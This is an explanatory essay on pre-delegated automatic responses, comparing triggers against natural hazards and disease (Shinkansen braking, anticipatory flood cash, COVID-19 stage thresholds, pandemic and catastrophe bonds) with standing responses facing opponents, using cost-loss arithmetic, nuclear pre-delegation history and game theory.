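# Pre-Delegated Automatic Responses Against Nature and Against Opponents

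## What is a pre-delegated automatic response, and when is an environment adversarial?

A pre-delegated automatic response is an action that someone settles in advance and that a machine or a subordinate carries out as soon as a stated condition holds, without going back to ask. Railways, flood defences and armed forces rely on such responses, mainly because there may be no time to ask, or nobody left to ask. Granting this authority beforehand is called pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that for centuries naval commanders sailed with written orders for situations in which nobody at home could reach them.

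On 11 March 2011 a seismograph on the Pacific coast of Miyagi, in north-eastern Japan, registered shaking above a set level. The warning system cut the power along about 170 km of the Tohoku Shinkansen high-speed line, and the emergency brakes came on about three seconds later, according to the Government of Japan (2013). Two trains were running in that section at about 270 km/h.

A missile unit's commander may have orders to fire if he loses contact with headquarters. Iran's forces have come close to this arrangement in 2026. After American and Israeli strikes killed much of the country's leadership, its foreign minister said military units were acting on "general instructions" given to them in advance, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*.

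The two arrangements are similar in design, but the earthquake would have happened whatever the railway had installed. An enemy who learns of the missile unit's orders can deliberately cut its communications, avoid cutting them, or decide not to attack.

### The parts of a standing response

A standing response is a pre-delegated action that stays in force until something triggers it, someone withdraws it or it expires. It has five distinct parts: a trigger, an action, a delegate, its visibility to others, and the possibility, if any, of recalling it.

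The trigger is the observed signal, and the event is what the signal is meant to indicate. For the railway, the trigger is a seismograph reading and the event is dangerous shaking at the track. For the missile unit, the trigger is silence on the line and the event is a destroyed headquarters. A trigger without the event, such as silence caused by a broken cable, is a false alarm. An event without the trigger is a miss. With a given sensor, a designer who wants fewer misses usually has to accept more false alarms. American nuclear planners faced a related problem, which Feaver and Geers call the "always-never dilemma". The weapons always had to be available, even after a surprise attack, but could never be used by accident or without authority. Many measures that helped meet one requirement put the other at risk.

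The action can be as narrow as opening a circuit breaker or as loose as a set of general instructions. The delegate that carries it out is a machine or a subordinate, and one system can have both. According to the Mineta Transportation Institute, Japan's earthquake warning system brakes bullet trains automatically but only sounds an alarm for the operators of standard trains. A delegate needs both the means and the permission to act, and can have one without the other. In Cuba in 1962, according to the National Security Archive, Soviet commanders of the longer-range missiles probably could not have fired them without codes from Moscow, but commanders of the tactical nuclear units certainly could have fired theirs. Whether the tactical commanders also had permission is still disputed. A Soviet general later produced a draft order that would have granted it in case of an American landing, but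 the defence minister had never signed it.

The visibility of a pre-delegation policy matters only if an opponent is there to observe it. Feaver and Geers argue that revealing something about the policy helps deterrence, while revealing too much lets the enemy work out how to defeat it. Governments have differed widely in how much they reveal. American presidents are supposed to publish their delegations of authority in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but never did so for nuclear weapons. Silverman (2026), in *Khamenei orders Iran military response "without geographical limitations"*, reports that Iran's supreme leader had state media broadcast his instruction that "any kind and level of threat" should meet an immediate response. After such a public vow, an opponent must still guess at details such as what counts as a threat and who may decide that one has occurred.

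Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the missiles were launched under a standing response. *Khamenei out of contact with military during Israel-Iran exchange* (Bar and Kleiman, 2026) relays an anonymous source's claim, made to an opposition-linked network, that Iranian fire at Israel in June 2026 had most likely followed pre-set protocols while the leader was out of contact. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues the reverse about the opening salvos in February, on the grounds that the 137 missiles and 209 drones fired at the United Arab Emirates in one day look too well coordinated for units acting alone. Neither is strong evidence, because the June claim rests on one unnamed person, and units that share a plan written in peacetime can look coordinated without anyone coordinating them on the day.

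Designers find it hardest to guarantee that a pre-delegated response can be recalled. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, Malinovsky forbade the Soviet commander on the island to use any nuclear weapon "without orders from Moscow" (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, 1962). He could do so because the communication link to Cuba was working. If the loss of that link is the trigger, the response takes effect when nobody can call it off. Feaver and Geers note that authority should in theory revert to the president once reliable communication returns, but that this would be difficult to manage in a fast crisis.

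### Automation, pre-authorisation and commitment

People often use "automatic" for three different things.

Automation means that no human acts between the trigger and the response, as with the power cut on the Shinkansen line. Pre-authorisation means that a human acts without needing to ask permission. For example, on the same afternoon in 2011, the driver of a test train entering Sendai station felt strong shaking, saw a stop signal in his cab and put on the emergency brake himself (Japan Transport Safety Board, 2013). President Eisenhower's instructions of 1957 likewise pre-authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in listed circumstances when the urgency of the moment "clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority between Eisenhower's administration and Gerald Ford's.

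Commitment is a step that prevents a person from choosing otherwise later, or penalizes them for doing so. It requires neither a machine nor a delegate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of Cortez, who made it impossible for his own soldiers to retreat. Many armies that could not do this executed deserters instead, which made running at least as dangerous as standing. Another example is Henry V at Agincourt, who killed his French prisoners in full view of the enemy. In Shakespeare, Henry says he does this because the prisoners might free themselves, but a game theorist could also explain it as a way to show his troops that they would face French retribution if they lost.

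These properties combine in most of the possible ways. The railway's braking system is automatic, but its owners can switch it off or change the threshold next week, so it commits them to little. A commander with advance authority may see nothing in the sky and hold his fire, so pre-authorisation is a weaker commitment than a machine, but safer if the alarm is false. The press tends to blur these distinctions. RT's *«Военная хроника»: Иран создал свой аналог «Мёртвой руки»* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Telegram channel, likens Iran's scheme to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for retaliating after a first strike. Yet the channel reports no confirmed automatic mechanism, only regional commanders who have wider powers if they lose contact with the centre. The report is thin evidence, but if it is right, Iran's scheme is pre-authorisation.

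### Fixed and reacting environments

The distinction that matters most concerns the setting in which a rule operates, and it can be put exactly. A response rule *r* maps each signal *s* to an action *r*(*s*), where doing nothing counts as an action. Let *e* stand for whether the event happens, and let *L*(*a*, *e*) be the loss when action *a* coincides with *e*. In a non-adversarial environment the expected loss of a rule is

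Loss(*r*) = Σ P(*e*, *s*) × *L*(*r*(*s*), *e*)

where the sum runs over all combinations of event and signal. The joint probability P(*e*, *s*) has no *r* in it. Braking the trains changes how much harm an earthquake does, but it changes neither the chance of the earthquake nor the chance that the seismograph will register one. An engineer can therefore estimate P from records, compare rules on paper, choose the best and keep using it.

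In an adversarial environment someone with opposed interests chooses a course of action *b*, which may be to attack, to wait, or to fake the signal. He picks whatever serves him best given what he knows or expects of the rule. Game theorists call this his best response, here *b*\*(*r*), and the expected loss becomes

Loss(*r*) = Σ P(*e*, *s* | *b*\*(*r*)) × *L*(*r*(*s*), *e*)

Now *r* appears twice. Whoever changes the rule changes the reply to each signal and also how often the signals and events occur.

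An example with invented numbers shows how much an opponent's reaction can change the value of a standing response. Suppose that on any day the event has a 1% chance of happening, that the trigger detects nine events in ten, and that it fires falsely on 2% of quiet days. The loss is 100 from an unanswered event, 10 from an answered one, and 5 from a false alarm. With no response at all, the expected loss is 1 a day. The standing response reduces it to about 0.29, even though more than two alarms in three are false. If an opponent who benefits from false alarms learns to produce the signal on half of the quiet days, the loss rises to about 2.7, and the owner would be better off without the system. If the response instead deters half of the opponent's attacks, the loss falls to about 0.19. The same rule and hardware can produce all three results, and the owner could not predict which from records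 of past earthquakes or attacks.

Two groups of risk analysts disagreed on this point. Ezell and colleagues argued that conditioning probabilities on present knowledge works for terrorism just as it does for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with small counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look unpromising. He carries out the middle one, so the ranking turns out wrong because he used it. In another, an attacker who is unsure of his own chances adopts whichever attack the experts rate most likely to succeed. Their estimate then comes true, as it would have if they had generated it at random.

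Even if the defender keeps the analysis secret, it can lead to the wrong defence. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. The defender expects him to choose B and spends the whole budget defending against it. But the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and in the 40% of cases where it won't, he switches to A. Defending only against B therefore saves an expected 540,000 lives, while spreading the same budget over both plans saves 576,000. The attacker is not reacting to the defence. The defender has wrongly assumed that the attacker has the same information he does. This mistake cannot arise with a tornado, because a tornado does not act on information.

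Ezell and colleagues could answer that a good enough probability already takes the attacker's reasoning into account. Brown and Cox partly agree, since they accept that game trees or decision trees can model what an attacker may learn. The remaining disagreement is about where the probability comes from. An analyst puts the probability of a natural event into the calculation at the start, but gets the probability of an opponent's action at the end, after working out what the opponent wants, what he knows and how he will respond to the rule.

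An adversarial environment is a strategic environment in which the actors' interests are opposed. Political economists use the broader term "strategic environment", which Nurmi, in *Games*, defines as one with several goal-directed actors who are aware of one another and whose interactions produce the outcome. Allies and trading partners also meet that definition.

Whether a setting is hostile is also separate from whether the response is punitive. A siren that sends a city to its shelters in wartime punishes nobody, although an enemy may still set it off to stop work in the factories. Feaver and Geers make a similar distinction among nuclear weapons. They find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for air-defence missiles, which would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, than for weapons that would have landed on enemy territory and added greatly to the pressure to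 escalate. A punitive response can also be triggered without an enemy. A storm can cut a missile unit's communications as thoroughly as a bomb can, so the same trigger may have either a natural or a hostile cause.

### Best responses and the game of Chicken

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, once others react, a rational agent should stop asking what to do given what is likely to happen, and ask what to do given that the others have beliefs about what the agent will do. The standard answer is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

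The game of Chicken is the usual model for a confrontation that each side wants to win but neither wants to carry through. Two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. In the table below, each side can yield or hold. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are arbitrary except for their order, which defines the game.

| | B yields | B holds |
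|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A holds** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If B yields, A does better to hold (1 against 0). If B holds, A does better to yield (−1 against −10). The same goes for B, so there are two equilibria in which one side holds and the other yields, and nothing in the table favours either equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each side holds with some probability. Let *p* be the probability that B holds. A then expects −*p* from yielding and (1 − *p*) − 10*p* from holding, which are equal when *p* is 1/10. If each side holds one time in ten, they collide one time in a hundred. If the payoff from a collision is −*C* instead of −10, the probability of holding is 1/*C*, so drivers hold less often when collisions are worse.

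If a landslide replaces B, the situation is no longer a game. Suppose rocks block the road 5% of the time and A's payoffs stay the same. Driving on is worth 0.45 on average and turning off is worth −0.05, so A should drive on. A can make this a fixed policy because doing so won't make the rocks fall more often. But the chance that another driver will drive on depends on what that driver expects A to do, so it can't be determined without knowing that expectation.

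A standing response fixes one's own move in the table in advance. If A fixes "hold" and B knows it, B compares −1 with −10 and yields. If B does not know it, the step gains A nothing and leaves A unable to swerve. If B has also fixed "hold", both end up in the bottom right-hand cell. This is joint execution, in which both standing responses are carried out together and produce a result that neither side would have chosen.

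## Why is automation usually low-risk against natural hazards and disease?

A flood or a virus does not react to a response rule, so the designer can compare the options by arithmetic. Automatic action is usually the better choice when delay does serious harm and a false alarm does little, as is the case with many natural hazards.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have used the basic calculation for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström's work of 1922 and gives ice on a road as an example. A road authority can spread salt tonight at a cost *C*, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if ice forms. Salting costs *C* whatever the weather does. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. The authority should salt the road when

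*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*

If salt prevents only some of the accidents, *L* is the loss from those it prevents. With a cost of 10 and an avoidable loss of 100, the authority should salt the roads whenever the forecast chance of freezing is above 10%. This policy can still be the best available even if much of the salt goes on roads that don't freeze.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, notes that the ratio *C*/*L* is all that matters about a user for the decision. A hospital whose precaution is cheap relative to its potential loss should act on a forecast that a factory with a relatively expensive precaution can rightly ignore.

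The same arithmetic limits how much a forecast can save. Suppose ice forms on 5% of nights. Without a forecast, the authority should never salt, since salting every night costs 10 a night and never salting loses 5 a night on average. With a perfect forecast, it would salt only on the icy nights, at an average cost of 0.5 a night, so no forecast can save it more than 4.5 a night on average. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, a forecast has the greatest relative value when *C*/*L* equals the ordinary frequency of the event. Always acting and never acting then cost the same, so someone without a forecast has no reason to prefer either.

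The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that ice forms on about 10% of the nights with a 10% forecast. It also assumes that the user picks the threshold before seeing the results. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) applies the cost-loss model to road ice, but for each cost-loss ratio it selects whichever threshold gave the highest value. The result is the most the forecast could have been worth. The forecast will usually be worth less to a standing response, because its threshold is fixed in advance.

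### When to leave out the human check

The cost-loss rule determines whether a signal justifies action. Pre-delegation also involves choosing whether to act immediately or have someone check the signal first. Checking takes time but screens out some false alarms.

Let *p* now be the chance that a trigger is genuine once it has fired. *L* is the loss avoided by acting at once, and *d* is the share of *L* that could no longer be avoided after waiting for the check. *C* is the loss caused by acting on a false trigger, and *f* is the share of those actions that the check would stop.

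| | Trigger genuine (chance *p*) | False alarm (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | saves *L* | wastes *C* |
| **Check first** | saves (1 − *d*)*L* | wastes (1 − *f*)*C* on average |

The ordinary expense of responding to a genuine event is the same in both rows, so it drops out of the comparison. In the first column, acting at once is better by *dL*. In the second, it is worse by *fC*. Weighting each difference by its probability gives the condition for automating:

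*p*·*d*·*L* > (1 − *p*)·*f*·*C*

Suppose a trigger is genuine six times in ten, and a genuine event threatens a loss of 100. Waiting for a check before acting means losing half of that, but the check stops 80% of unnecessary actions, each of which causes a loss of 10. On average, acting at once saves 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 and loses 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 through unnecessary actions, so automation has a net benefit of 26.8 each time the trigger fires.

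These numbers leave a wide margin for error, so a designer with only rough estimates can still be fairly confident that automation is better. If only one number changes, automation remains better until fewer than about 14% of triggers are genuine, the loss from a needless action rises from 10 to about 94, or the share lost by waiting falls from a half to about a twentieth.

The formula also favors the human check, because it assumes that the checker never stops a needed response. If the checker wrongly stops one in ten, automation gains another 0.6 × 0.1 × 50 = 3 in the example. However, the formula counts only average losses, so the designer should examine the worst case separately where a single unneeded response could be ruinous.

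### Trains, cash and vaccines

Automatic braking on earthquake warnings easily satisfies the condition. At the speed Shinkansen trains were running in March 2011, each would have travelled another 750 metres if a controller had taken ten seconds to check the seismograph reading. So *d* is large, while a false alarm only delays some passengers.

People have days to decide how to respond to a flood on a large river, but relief money has usually arrived long after the water. In July 2020 the World Food Programme tried paying people beforehand along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage trigger. The first stage put staff on standby on 4 July, when forecasts gave a better than even chance that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days running. Staff then began telephoning households on existing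 lists of vulnerable people. The second stage released the money on 11 July, when the five-day forecast put the water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

The agency sent 4,500 taka to each of 23,434 households, more than half of them on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the central gauge. Anticipation Hub puts the sum at US$53, and Pople and colleagues equate it to about two weeks of food. In the 2019 flood, cash reached people about 100 days after the peak. The cost-loss rule applies at both stages, since phone calls are cheap enough to justify on an early, uncertain forecast, and the payments can wait for a better one.

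Pople and colleagues measured the effect by comparing paid households with unpaid households on the same lists. The agency had contracted only one mobile-money company, so households without a working account there received nothing. Ten to twelve weeks later, the researchers surveyed 6,803 households chosen for payment and 2,235 that had missed out. About 84% of paid households had given their children three meals the day before, against 80% of unpaid households. Life satisfaction was about 2.4 on a ten-point scale, against 2.0. Paid households had also been 23% more likely to move their livestock to safety before the flood. In a later, smaller survey, 29% of unpaid households recalled that an adult had gone a whole day without food during the flood, and paid households were 62% less likely to report this.

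This was not a randomised trial, and the paid group had slightly more schooling. A larger limitation, which concerns *d*, is that the study compares early cash with no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would have remained if the money had come promptly after the flood. Among households paid on 14 July, those with more days between the payment and their local flood peak seemed to feed their children better, but the result disappears once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they tested. The evidence on *C* is easier to interpret. Money sent before a flood that never comes still goes to poor families, who spend most of it on food, so a false alarm wastes much less than the sum paid.

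There is little evidence from outside Bangladesh. Pople and colleagues cite a study by Mogge, Roeckert and Kraehnert (2025) of payments to Mongolian herders before severe winter weather. They also cite a review of 900 studies of humanitarian programmes, only eight of which were impact evaluations of the emergency phase. They warn that Bangladesh has unusually accurate river forecasts. Where forecasts are less accurate, *p* is lower and the case for paying early is weaker.

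Under a standing order for vaccination, a doctor signs a protocol once, and nurses or pharmacists may then vaccinate anyone who meets its written criteria without asking the doctor about each patient. A patient who has to come back for an appointment may never return, and so may never get the vaccine. The protocol also lists the allergies and conditions that rule a vaccine out, so the doctor has done most of the checking in advance and would prevent few mistakes by reviewing each patient.

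### Hospital admissions as a trigger

From May 2020, Austin, Texas, used standing thresholds to guide restrictions across its metropolitan area of about 2.2 million people, a much more disruptive response than a payment or a vaccine. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which had four stages, from advice to avoid large gatherings up to a stay-at-home order. The trigger was the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. The researchers preferred admissions to case counts, which rose and fell with the amount of testing, and to deaths, which lagged infections by weeks.

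Yang and colleagues used simulations to find the thresholds. Their model gave each day in a stage ten times the social cost of a day in the stage below. They searched for the thresholds with the lowest total social cost that kept intensive-care patients within the city's 331 beds in at least 95% of simulated years. The resulting rule tightened restrictions when average daily admissions passed 10, 20 and 120, and kept each stage in place for at least two weeks. They then tested other rules in the same model.

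| Rule | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, set to protect intensive care | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, set to protect intensive care | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, set to protect total hospital beds | 0 | 20% |
| French thresholds, using intensive-care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard thresholds, using new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French rule does badly on both counts because hospital beds fill some time after infections rise. By the time occupancy triggers a lockdown, many of the patients who will arrive in the following weeks are already infected, so the lockdown has to last longer. The comparison favours Austin's rule, since the researchers tested every rule in the model they had used to optimise their own. But the ranking illustrates how much a rule's performance depends on its signal, even when every rule has the same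 aim.

An epidemic also fits the definition of a non-adversarial environment imperfectly, because restrictions reduce infections and so affect how often the rule is triggered. Yang and colleagues could still calculate that effect, because a virus spreads through people's contacts and does not change how it spreads when a city publishes its thresholds.

People's behaviour was harder to predict. The model assumed that each stage would cut transmission by a fixed amount, so the 95% guarantee would have failed if people had been less careful than assumed. An earlier two-stage version for Austin, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, raised the possibility that an outbreak confined to nursing homes or homeless people would trigger a lockdown that the rest of the city did not need.

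City officials kept more control than a railway gives its train drivers. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive-care beds from 331 to 200, and the researchers advised lower thresholds for the two strictest stages. The city delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise, to avoid damaging public trust. It entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of intensive-care patients peaked just below 200 on 12 January. This is a single success, and it had almost no margin. Human involvement was still reasonable, because taking a few days to decide did little harm, while an unnecessary lockdown would have done a great deal.

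### Two disappointing triggers

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility responded poorly to disease, even though no disease was trying to evade it. The Bank set it up in 2016, after donors had been slow to fund the Ebola response in West Africa (World Bank, 2020). It consisted of a cash fund and an insurance fund. The insurance fund was backed partly by bonds whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak met a list of conditions.

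Starting in 2018, Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo, but the insurance did not pay. Strohecker reported that, according to World Bank official Michael Bennett, the bonds required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths "in more than one country". The cash fund had a much lower threshold and could release money after as few as 30 Ebola deaths in one country, according to MyJoyOnline.

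COVID-19 triggered the insurance, but late. The last condition was met on 31 March 2020, when the virus was already circulating worldwide, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. An outside firm confirmed the result on 16 April, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. On 27 April, a steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries (World Bank, 2020), an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money arrived by 30 September, up to six months after the trigger. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* called the funding "small and not rapid".

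The designers demanded so much proof that most of the inequality's *d*·*L* was gone before the trigger could fire. They also automated only the trigger and left the allocation and transfers to committees. *Consider inequality* notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions. *The devil’s in the detail* quotes Lawrence Summers, formerly the Bank's chief economist, calling the facility "an embarrassing mistake", along with other criticism of its design.

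The trigger was cautious because bondholders lose money whenever it fires, whether the alarm is false or genuine, so they want it to fire seldom. The country bears the losses when the trigger misses an outbreak. The threshold the two sides negotiate may therefore not be the one that minimises the country's losses, even though the contract does not affect how the disease behaves.

The same conflict came up over Jamaica's catastrophe bond. The bond divides the island and the sea around it into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, since low pressure goes with high winds. If a hurricane crosses a box with its pressure below the threshold, Jamaica receives between 30% and 100% of the bond's money.

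Hurricane Beryl passed south of Jamaica in July 2024. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that it crossed six of the boxes, but its pressure did not fall low enough in any of them to trigger a payout, so Jamaica got nothing from the $150 million bond. According to Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, a track 15 km further north or a pressure 10 millibars lower would have released at least $45 million. Bretton Woods Project (2024) quotes Ahmed and Rambarran, writing for a group of climate-vulnerable countries, as saying that such rigidity "protects investors but leaves Jamaica vulnerable". It also quotes a World Bank official's reply that a bond which paid more often would attract fewer investors.

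Meenan argues that the trigger worked as intended when the bond did not pay out after Beryl. He notes that the designers meant the bond for losses expected about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was only the fifth most costly storm in 25 years relative to the economy. Twenty-five years is a short record, but the *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments* (2024) from Jamaica's Ministry of Finance supports him. Two days after the storm passed, the minister described the bond as protection against a category 5 or very intense category 4 hurricane making landfall, and Beryl had not made landfall. Meenan puts the government's costs at $85–200 million. A separate insurance policy paid $26.9 million, and a credit line of $207 million was available.

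Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 295 km/h. Nine days later, an independent firm confirmed that the country's catastrophe bond would pay the full $150 million, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The Caribbean's shared insurance facility, CCRIF, paid another $91.9 million within 14 days. The trigger worked, but the payout covered only a small share of the losses. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* (2026) estimates damage and losses at $12.2 billion. The bond covered just over 1% of that, and all the resources available to the government, including a later loan from the International Monetary Fund, covered about 9%.

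### Why such errors are usually limited

A false alarm about a natural hazard does roughly as much harm as the designer expected. Needless braking delays a train, and a needless payment loses at most the amount paid. Because the hazard does not react to the system, this harm does not multiply once the system is in service.

Misses can be far worse, as a failure to pay out after Hurricane Melissa would have been. But a system that misses a hurricane normally leaves its owner no worse off than having no system, apart from its price. The main exception is an owner who relies on the system and has dropped other precautions. Jamaica avoided this by holding several kinds of cover, with savings for ordinary storms and the bond for extreme ones.

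Experience also helps, because past events come from nearly the same distribution as future ones. Suppose a trigger has fired 20 times and 12 of those firings were genuine. The estimate of *p* is 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.11. Even two standard errors lower, at 0.38, it is far above the 0.14 below which the human check would be preferable in the earlier example, so 20 firings are enough to justify automation. If an opponent were choosing when to set off the trigger, the same record would be little help in predicting whether the next firing would be genuine.

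Learning is slower when events are rare. A bond meant to pay out about once in 42 years may never do so during an official's career, so its designers must rely on simulated storms. Jamaica bought a new bond in May 2026, with cover increased to $200 million. Modellers put the yearly chance of a payout at 3.86%, compared with 2.34% for the old bond, but the World Bank had changed modelling firms, so the difference alone is not proof that the new bond is easier to trigger. Investors receive a margin of 6.75% a year for bearing an expected loss of 2.48%. That premium is the cost of better protection, so Jamaica cannot simply loosen a threshold that is too tight.

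Sometimes the lesson is to depend less on a trigger, for example by storing supplies in advance. The World Bank's pandemic facility, which closed in April 2021, had a trigger that required a second country to report cases. When Ebola broke out in Congo and Uganda in 2026, part of the response came from emergency supplies already in a Kinshasa warehouse and a laboratory already working in eastern Congo (World Bank, 2026).

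### When people react to the rule

Many rules against natural hazards work through people, who do react. In the simplest case, people ignore a warning. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate *q*, the chance that someone acts on a warning, to the cost-loss model. The expected loss is *pL* without a warning and *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL* with one, so the warning reduces the expected loss by *q*(*pL* − *C*).

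If compliance were fixed, the best threshold would still be *C*/*L*, though each warning would be worth less. If *p* is 20%, *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, a warning that everyone obeys saves 10, and one that a quarter of people obey saves 2.5. But people may stop listening after many false alarms, and a forecaster who expects this should warn less often than this threshold implies. Automatic brakes avoid the problem because false alarms don't make them less likely to respond.

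A worse problem arises when the response harms whoever supplies the signal. Governments learn of foreign outbreaks largely from the affected country. If trading partners automatically ban that country's goods or travellers when it reports an outbreak, it has a reason to stay quiet. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011) analyse reporting as a game in which a government knows more about its own outbreak than others do, and weighs the medical help a report may bring against the sanctions. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, links fear of trade and travel barriers to late reporting.

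A short calculation brings out what matters. Let *S* be the cost of the bans, *A* the value of the help, and *h* the chance that others discover the outbreak anyway and impose the same bans, without offering help. Reporting costs *S* − *A*, and hiding costs *hS* on average. The government does better to report when

*A* > (1 − *h*)*S*

With bans costing 100 and help worth 20, it will hide an outbreak that has an even chance of discovery, since 20 is less than 50. If the chance of discovery rises to 90%, it will report, since 20 is more than 10. Trading partners can therefore get earlier reports by offering more help, by imposing milder bans, or by watching for outbreaks themselves. A stricter automatic ban works in the opposite direction, and may leave them less safe than a weaker one. (The calculation leaves out the harm that hiding does to the country's own people, which gives a responsible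 government a further reason to report.)

Farmers face a similar choice about whether to report disease when the authorities kill every animal on an infected farm. Suppose a flock is worth 1,000 and a farmer who hides the disease has a 40% chance of losing it all to inspectors. Hiding costs him 400 on average, while reporting without compensation costs 1,000, so he reports only if compensation exceeds 600. If it is lower, he may prefer to sell the birds quickly, which spreads the infection. If compensation exceeded the market price, someone might infect healthy birds to collect it. Deliberately triggering a response in this way is a standard tactic of opponents.

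The virus in the flock, like a flood, has no strategy, but the environment is partly adversarial because the farmer controls the trigger and pays for the response. A designer can often avoid this problem by taking the signal from a source with no stake in the outcome. Jamaica's bond used US National Hurricane Center pressure data, which neither the government nor the investors could alter. The pandemic bonds relied on World Health Organization outbreak reports, which depend much more on what governments choose to disclose.

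### When pathogens evolve

Pathogens behave more like opponents than storms do. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so a rule of prescribing it for every sore throat makes it less likely to work on later infections.

Evolution can even make a trigger fail. Many clinics use a rapid test to decide whether to treat a patient for malaria. The test detects HRP2, a protein that the most common deadly malaria parasite normally produces. Some parasites have lost the gene for it and can cause illness without turning the test positive. Where clinics follow the test strictly, people carrying these parasites go untreated and pass them on. After enough generations, the result looks much like an opponent's deliberate evasion of the rule.

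Parasites can evolve to evade a diagnostic test, but they do not study it for weaknesses. A mutation spreads only once it brings an immediate advantage, and laboratories can usually track the spread by sampling. The World Health Organization advises countries to change malaria tests when missing genes cause more than about 5% of cases to go undetected. This works because parasites cannot deliberately avoid being sampled. An enemy who found a similar gap in a warning system could keep it hidden by not using it until he attacked.

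## What can an opponent do once a response is automatic?

An opponent who knows how a standing response works can try to attack without setting it off, or to set it off without attacking.

### Staying below the threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Money launderers responded by splitting large sums into deposits just under that amount. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, so investigators now have to judge whether a customer who makes several $9,500 deposits is evading the rule or runs a business that takes in that much cash.

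An opponent who knows any fixed threshold can repeatedly act just below it. Suppose a state automatically responds to any border incident that does at least 10 units of damage. An opponent can stage twelve incidents of 9 units each, doing 108 units of damage without triggering a response. Lowering the threshold to 5 limits him to smaller incidents, but the state must then also respond to every accident and brawl that does between 5 and 10 units of damage. A storm can fall just short of a threshold by chance, as Hurricane Beryl did in Jamaica, but an opponent can do so deliberately every time.

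An opponent can also keep the damage within the range of ordinary breakdowns. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers worldwide.

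### Moving to another target

American airports began screening every passenger for weapons in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Airport screening did not stop terrorists from taking guns into other places, such as embassies.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Nature plays with dice* that a defender facing chance should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while a defender facing a strategic attacker should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site. An example with invented numbers shows why. An undefended hit would do 90 units of damage at site A and 60 at site B. The defender has 20 emergency crews, and each crew reduces the damage at its own site by 3 units. A storm, if it comes, has a two-in-three chance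 of hitting A. An attacker hits whichever site would suffer more damage.

| Crews at A and B | Damage if A is hit | Damage if B is hit | Average loss to a storm | Loss to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 15 and 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 12 and 8 | 54 | 36 | 48 | 54 |

Against storms, the best plan is to send every crew to A, where each saves 2 units on average instead of 1. Against an attacker, that plan leaves B as the obvious target, so the defender does best to make the two sites equally unattractive. The bottom row shows the crews divided in proportion to the value of the sites. Golany and colleagues call this common practice, but it isn't the best plan against either storms or an attacker.

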